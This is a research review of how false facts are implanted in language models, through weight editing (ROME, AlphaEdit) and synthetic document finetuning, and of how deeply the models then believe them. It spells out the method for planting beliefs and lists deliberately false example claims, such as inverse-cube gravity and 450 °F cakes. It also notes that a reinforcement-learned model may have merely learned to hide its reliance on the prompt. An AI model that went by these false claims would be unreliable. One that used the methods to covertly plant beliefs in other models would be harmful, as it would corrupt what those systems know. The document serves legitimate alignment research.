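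If putting the new fact in the prompt worked well, that would be further evidence that the model can work out the consequences, but the results conflict. Cohen and colleagues got their best scores this way. In Cao and colleagues' tests on LLaMA 2 7B, a prompt-based method scored only 6% on Compositionality I and 0% on Compositionality II, below ROME.

Some evidence that models store related facts separately doesn't depend on the editing method. Qin and colleagues calculated gradient similarity from the weights before the edit. If a model derived DiCaprio's language from his citizenship, the two answers should depend on many of the same weights. But the similarity was often low for logically related facts. Logical generalisation also includes reversing symmetric relations such as "sibling of". Models fail to reverse facts after ordinary finetuning too (the reversal curse), so an editor's failure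 to do so isn't necessarily caused by the editing method.

A third possibility is that the model stores several copies of a fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer needs a second copy in its upper layers to use the fact as the last step of a two-hop question. Editing the lower copy would leave the upper one unchanged, which would explain the near-zero scores on Compositionality II.

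Cao and colleagues' own method fits this explanation. It changes the model's internal vectors in the middle and later layers as the model answers, without changing the weights. It scored 25% on Compositionality II in LLaMA 2 7B and 45% in GPT-2 XL, though it installed the edited fact itself less reliably than ROME. However, a separate detector controls when the change is applied, so the detector may have helped identify who the question was about.

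Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. Someone who learned that DiCaprio was a Syrian citizen would still have good reason to think he speaks English, so a model that keeps "English" after the edit may be giving the better answer, whether or not it has linked language to citizenship. Failures are more informative when the edited fact strictly implies the consequence, as it does for siblings.

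If a weight edit changes a fact but not the facts that follow from it, that is weak evidence that the model stores facts separately. A change in those other facts is also ambiguous, because the same edit can make the model give the new answer to a negated question. A better test would change the fact wherever the model uses it, then compare the fact's real consequences with statements that are just as similar to it but should stay the same. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do not change facts this thoroughly, and AlphaEdit has done poorly in tests of how deeply a model believes an edited fact.

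## What happens when a false fact is taught through documents

In synthetic document finetuning, one language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers finetune another on them. This imitates ordinary learning more closely than a weight edit does, because the claim appears in many contexts, the model learns it through next-token prediction, and gradient descent determines which weights change.

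Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like a fact from pretraining. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and some implications. The description settles questions that a bare claim leaves open. For example, if gravity followed a different law, would the Earth's year change length?
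2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think of specific documents of each type, write them, and then criticise and revise them. This gives 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without these measures, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
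4. Finetune on the mixture with next-token prediction, leaving the tag out of the training error. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights.

Teaching a false fact through documents still differs from pretraining. It happens after the model has learned nearly everything else, and it uses about 20 million tokens on one claim, far more than pretraining includes for most real facts.

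### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They grouped the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks |
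| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days |

The study compared document finetuning with prompting and with weight editing using AlphaEdit. For each claim, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the prompting method used the one that worked best.

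Slocum and colleagues measured generality, the first part of belief depth, with practical tasks that depend on the claim, questions about its consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities. Prompting and document finetuning both led the models to use most of the claims, though the models used egregious claims less often in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to get the models to use the claims. High scores for claims about events after the training cutoff are weak evidence that a method worked, because the unedited model already found many of those claims plausible.

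AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It replaces one object with another in a short sentence, so the researchers had to break each description into single statements. Some statements, such as one about the margin in the Kansas vote, had long subjects. Short statements lost the context that connected them, and long ones made the vector that AlphaEdit edits less distinct. More rewordings of each statement did not reliably help.

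The size of the weight change does not explain the difference. When Slocum and colleagues restricted the LoRA matrices to rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit, document finetuning worked much less well after one pass through the documents but recovered after ten. The comparison is loose, because LoRA usually changes many matrices while ROME changes one, but it suggests that the difference comes from the range of text the change has to fit.

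### Cakes at 450 °F

One of the 24 claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C). The implanted description also included other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Slocum and colleagues use this case to illustrate the three tests of generality:

- A practical task asks for the code of a smart oven. The request gives no baking temperature, so the model has to supply one. A model that uses the claim will write 450.
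- A question about consequences asks for safety rules in a commercial bakery. The model has to recall the temperature and then work out what hotter ovens mean for the staff.
- A Fermi estimate asks what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The temperature affects how long an oven lasts, which affects how often a bakery replaces it, and so the cost.

A lookup table that returned "450 °F" for baking temperature would help with the code, but the other two tasks also require knowledge about burns or the wear on ovens. For those, the model has to combine the false claim with knowledge from pretraining, as Feng and colleagues' model did when it used John Doe's invented home city to work out which language people there speak.

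The full answers that Slocum and colleagues print for another claim show why such results should be interpreted carefully. The false claim was that a Dr. Elena Marconi, who is invented, discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously prefer prices in Fibonacci ratios. The finetuned model recommended that a finance degree include psychology, and cited Marconi and several other invented details from the description. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of courses combining psychology and finance, it named the research as a cause of demand. It then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and $64,350, but nothing in this calculation followed from the claim. For Fermi estimates, the judge was instructed to look for specific details of the false description, so a model can pass by mentioning the claim without using it in the arithmetic.

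Although the documents were in English, the finetuned models gave answers consistent with the claims equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, most facts in Oji and colleagues' study did not transfer from English to Persian. The two results are compatible because the model in the new study was over 100 times larger and had seen each claim in thousands of documents.

### Doubt, debate and longer reasoning

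Robustness, the second part of belief depth, is higher after document finetuning than after prompting. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that supported the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had only received a prompt often gave up the claim, while models finetuned on documents usually kept it, except for some egregious claims.

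In reality, Kansas voters rejected the amendment, with 59% against. When told to doubt what they had learned, the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result, but the finetuned model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debate, however, Claude mostly argued that such a narrow margin could not have changed the law so quickly. A person with a true belief could also have dismissed this weak objection.

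Stronger evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the finetuned models gave up many of the false claims. But for most types of claim, a search that returned the false account had a similar effect on the original model. Models seem to give great weight to authoritative text in the prompt, whether it is true or false, so a model that abandoned a claim in this test did not necessarily hold it weakly.

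Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried different ways of extending its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the claims, and the model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about baking cakes, its reasoning included the common advice to use 350 °F, but its answer was still 450 °F. They suggest that training a model to reason does little to make it re-examine claims it already treats as true.

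### Whether the claim looks true inside the model

The third part of belief depth is how the model represents the claim internally. The researchers trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones about unrelated subjects, then applied them to the implanted claims. After prompting or document finetuning, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatantly false claims.

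This result alone cannot establish belief, because prompting also produced it, and the prompted models readily gave up the claims when questioned. The probe may detect which answer the model treats as correct in the current context.

In a stricter test, researchers used documents to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not implanted, for a total of 60 subjects. They trained a probe on 59 subjects, including false claims, and tested it on the remaining one, so the probe could learn any sign that implanted falsehoods share. It identified most of these falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found no linear difference between the missed claims and genuine knowledge.

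The probe may succeed by detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues broke it down into sparse autoencoder features and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected their style. The true implanted claims partly control for this, but documents about true and false claims may still differ in how surprising they make the claims sound.

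### Why some claims resist

The finetuned model was most clearly inconsistent about the inverse-cube law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

A short calculation, not from the paper, shows how much else this claim contradicts. If gravity weakens as $1/r^n$, the time $T$ that a planet takes to complete a circular orbit of radius $r$ satisfies

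$$\frac{GMm}{r^n}=\frac{4\pi^2mr}{T^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T^2\propto r^{\,n+1}$$

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. With $n=2$, its year lasts about 12 Earth years, as astronomers observe. With $n=3$, it would last about 27 if the Earth's year stayed the same. To accept $n=3$, the model would have to revise its knowledge of every planet or find a reason why the law doesn't apply to them, whereas accepting a false number of votes in Kansas would require far fewer changes.

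On the conceptual view, the false claim about gravity fails to take hold because the model's other knowledge supports the true law, so documents that cover only the law cannot replace it. If facts were not linked to each other, a false law of gravity should be no harder to implant than a false election result, provided the model had stored the true versions equally firmly.

That condition probably does not hold, because pretraining text states the law of gravity far more often than the result of one state referendum. Resistance to a false fact could therefore come from how often the true fact is repeated instead of its links to other facts. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false option in two-option questions predicted the success of the training fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. But either repetition or links could make that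 probability low. A better test would compare facts that appear equally often in training but differ in how many other facts depend on them.

The way the model failed is also hard to reconcile with the conceptual view. A model with well-organised knowledge would either keep using the old law or adopt the new one and revise what depends on it. This model used different laws in different tasks, which resembles the format-specific components that Elhelo and colleagues found. The documents may have changed what the model writes when it solves a problem but left mostly intact the knowledge it uses to check a text.

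A smaller experiment, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, tested whether related knowledge also changed. It taught three false facts to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and used probes on statements that each fact made more likely and on unrelated controls. In the smaller model, the probe results shifted for both the related statements and the controls. In the larger model, the controls shifted less, but the related statements did not always shift much. Training on documents can therefore have the same two problems as editing weights: the change can spread to unrelated knowledge, or not spread far enough to related knowledge.

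### What variety in the documents adds

To find out why document finetuning generalises, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. More variety made little difference to performance on direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved performance on practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences and Fermi estimates.

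They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its other knowledge. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that retelling a document in other genres helped more than paraphrasing it. But varied documents are also more likely to state the consequences used in the tests. Among thousands of texts on baking at 450 °F, some may well discuss bakery safety or the wear on ovens. The model could then recall these consequences as separate facts. Researchers could test this by removing every document that states a tested consequence and retraining the model.

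Repeating a much smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps taught the more plausible claims equally well. But for one egregiously false claim about a made-up programming convention, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%, as measured with open-ended questions.

Making the documents look more realistic or giving them more credible sources had little effect. Even when a notice at the top said that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, the model's belief weakened only for the egregious claims. When asked, the model could easily recognise from the notice that the documents were false.

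If the model learned claims by evaluating them, the notice should have had a much larger effect. Training on next-token prediction does little to make a model evaluate claims, because the text after the notice is still about baking cakes at 450 °F, and learning the claim still helps predict that text.

One kind of warning prevented the model from learning the false facts. When a system prompt in the training conversations said that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true, the model stopped using them once the prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective in plain documents.

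### A claim that appears only in the prompt

Document finetuning puts a claim into the weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the same behaviour for any claim placed in the prompt, without training on that claim. They call the method prompt-conditioned synthetic document finetuning. It changes what the model can see while it learns to predict each document $d$:

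$$\text{one claim: } -\sum_d\log p(d\mid\text{tag}),\qquad \text{many claims: } -\sum_f\sum_{d\in D_f}\log p(d\mid f)$$

In ordinary document finetuning, the tag contains no information about the claim, so the model has to store the claim. In the new method, a statement of the claim comes before each document, so the model can read it there and learn the general skill of writing as if such a statement were true.

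The main experiments tested Qwen3-8B on claims that had not appeared in training. The belief rate was the share of answers that used the claim without citing the prompt as its source, including in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the model came close to models finetuned on the tested claim itself, except when the claim concerned events after the cutoff. For example, when given the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it subtracted 1995 from 2023 and gave the company's age as 28. It had seen no documents about this claim, so it must have worked out the consequence. This partly answers the objection that the documents supply the implications. However, the claim was in the prompt, and models also reverse and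 combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt.

The implanted claims were less stable than those from ordinary document finetuning. Models stopped following them more often when the user objected or asked a question that assumed the true fact. Using a larger model did not remove the problem either. A 27-billion-parameter model followed the claims about 90% of the time, but it followed them without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time.

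Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, which on some tests matched that of ordinary document finetuning. But the reward used nearly the same criteria as the belief rate, and they acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

They therefore also examined its internal vectors with a Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map to estimate which words a middle layer's vector would lead the model to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the prompt-conditioned model did. This is evidence against the possibility that the model represents the claim as false internally while responding as if it were true. But training also made these words less prominent for false statements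 outside the special tag, so the method may have made the model less likely to represent false statements as false in general.

### Whether the model believes the claim

The percentages in these studies depend on how the judge, a language model, scores answers that don't address the false claim. In their test of consequences, Slocum and colleagues generally told the judge to count such answers as agreeing with the truth. In their Fermi estimates, they counted them as ambiguous and left them out. Sutradhar and Roger kept ambiguous answers in the total. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers use the false claim, 10 state the truth and 70 mention neither. The belief rate is 20% if the 70 count as agreeing with the truth, and 67% if they are left out. It is therefore safer to compare methods on the same test than to compare results from different tests.

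A more basic objection is that the model could be playing a role. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that acts as a believer would. It considers testing with harmful claims, because a model might refuse to play along with them, but finds that models don't always refuse. A reader's comment on the post proposes using a claim that is harmless until someone combines it with another fact. For example, if uranium were lighter than air, it would be safe to jump off a building on a block of it.

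Slocum and colleagues ran a related test in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend a claim was true often stopped pretending. Models that had learned the claim from documents stuck to it more often, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. This is good evidence against deliberate pretence in those cases, though the models could still be playing a role that training has made their default.

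The two studies avoid some of the difficulty by defining belief through behaviour. Slocum and colleagues ask whether a claim behaves like genuine knowledge, and Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model acts as if it believes. By this definition, the finetuned model believes the false result of the Kansas vote about as well as it believes many true ones. For gravity, the definition gives no single answer, because the model relies on the inverse-cube law in one task and rejects it in another. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* suggests that models have belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs. This description fits the gravity case better and allows for a model that holds some claims much more consistently than others.
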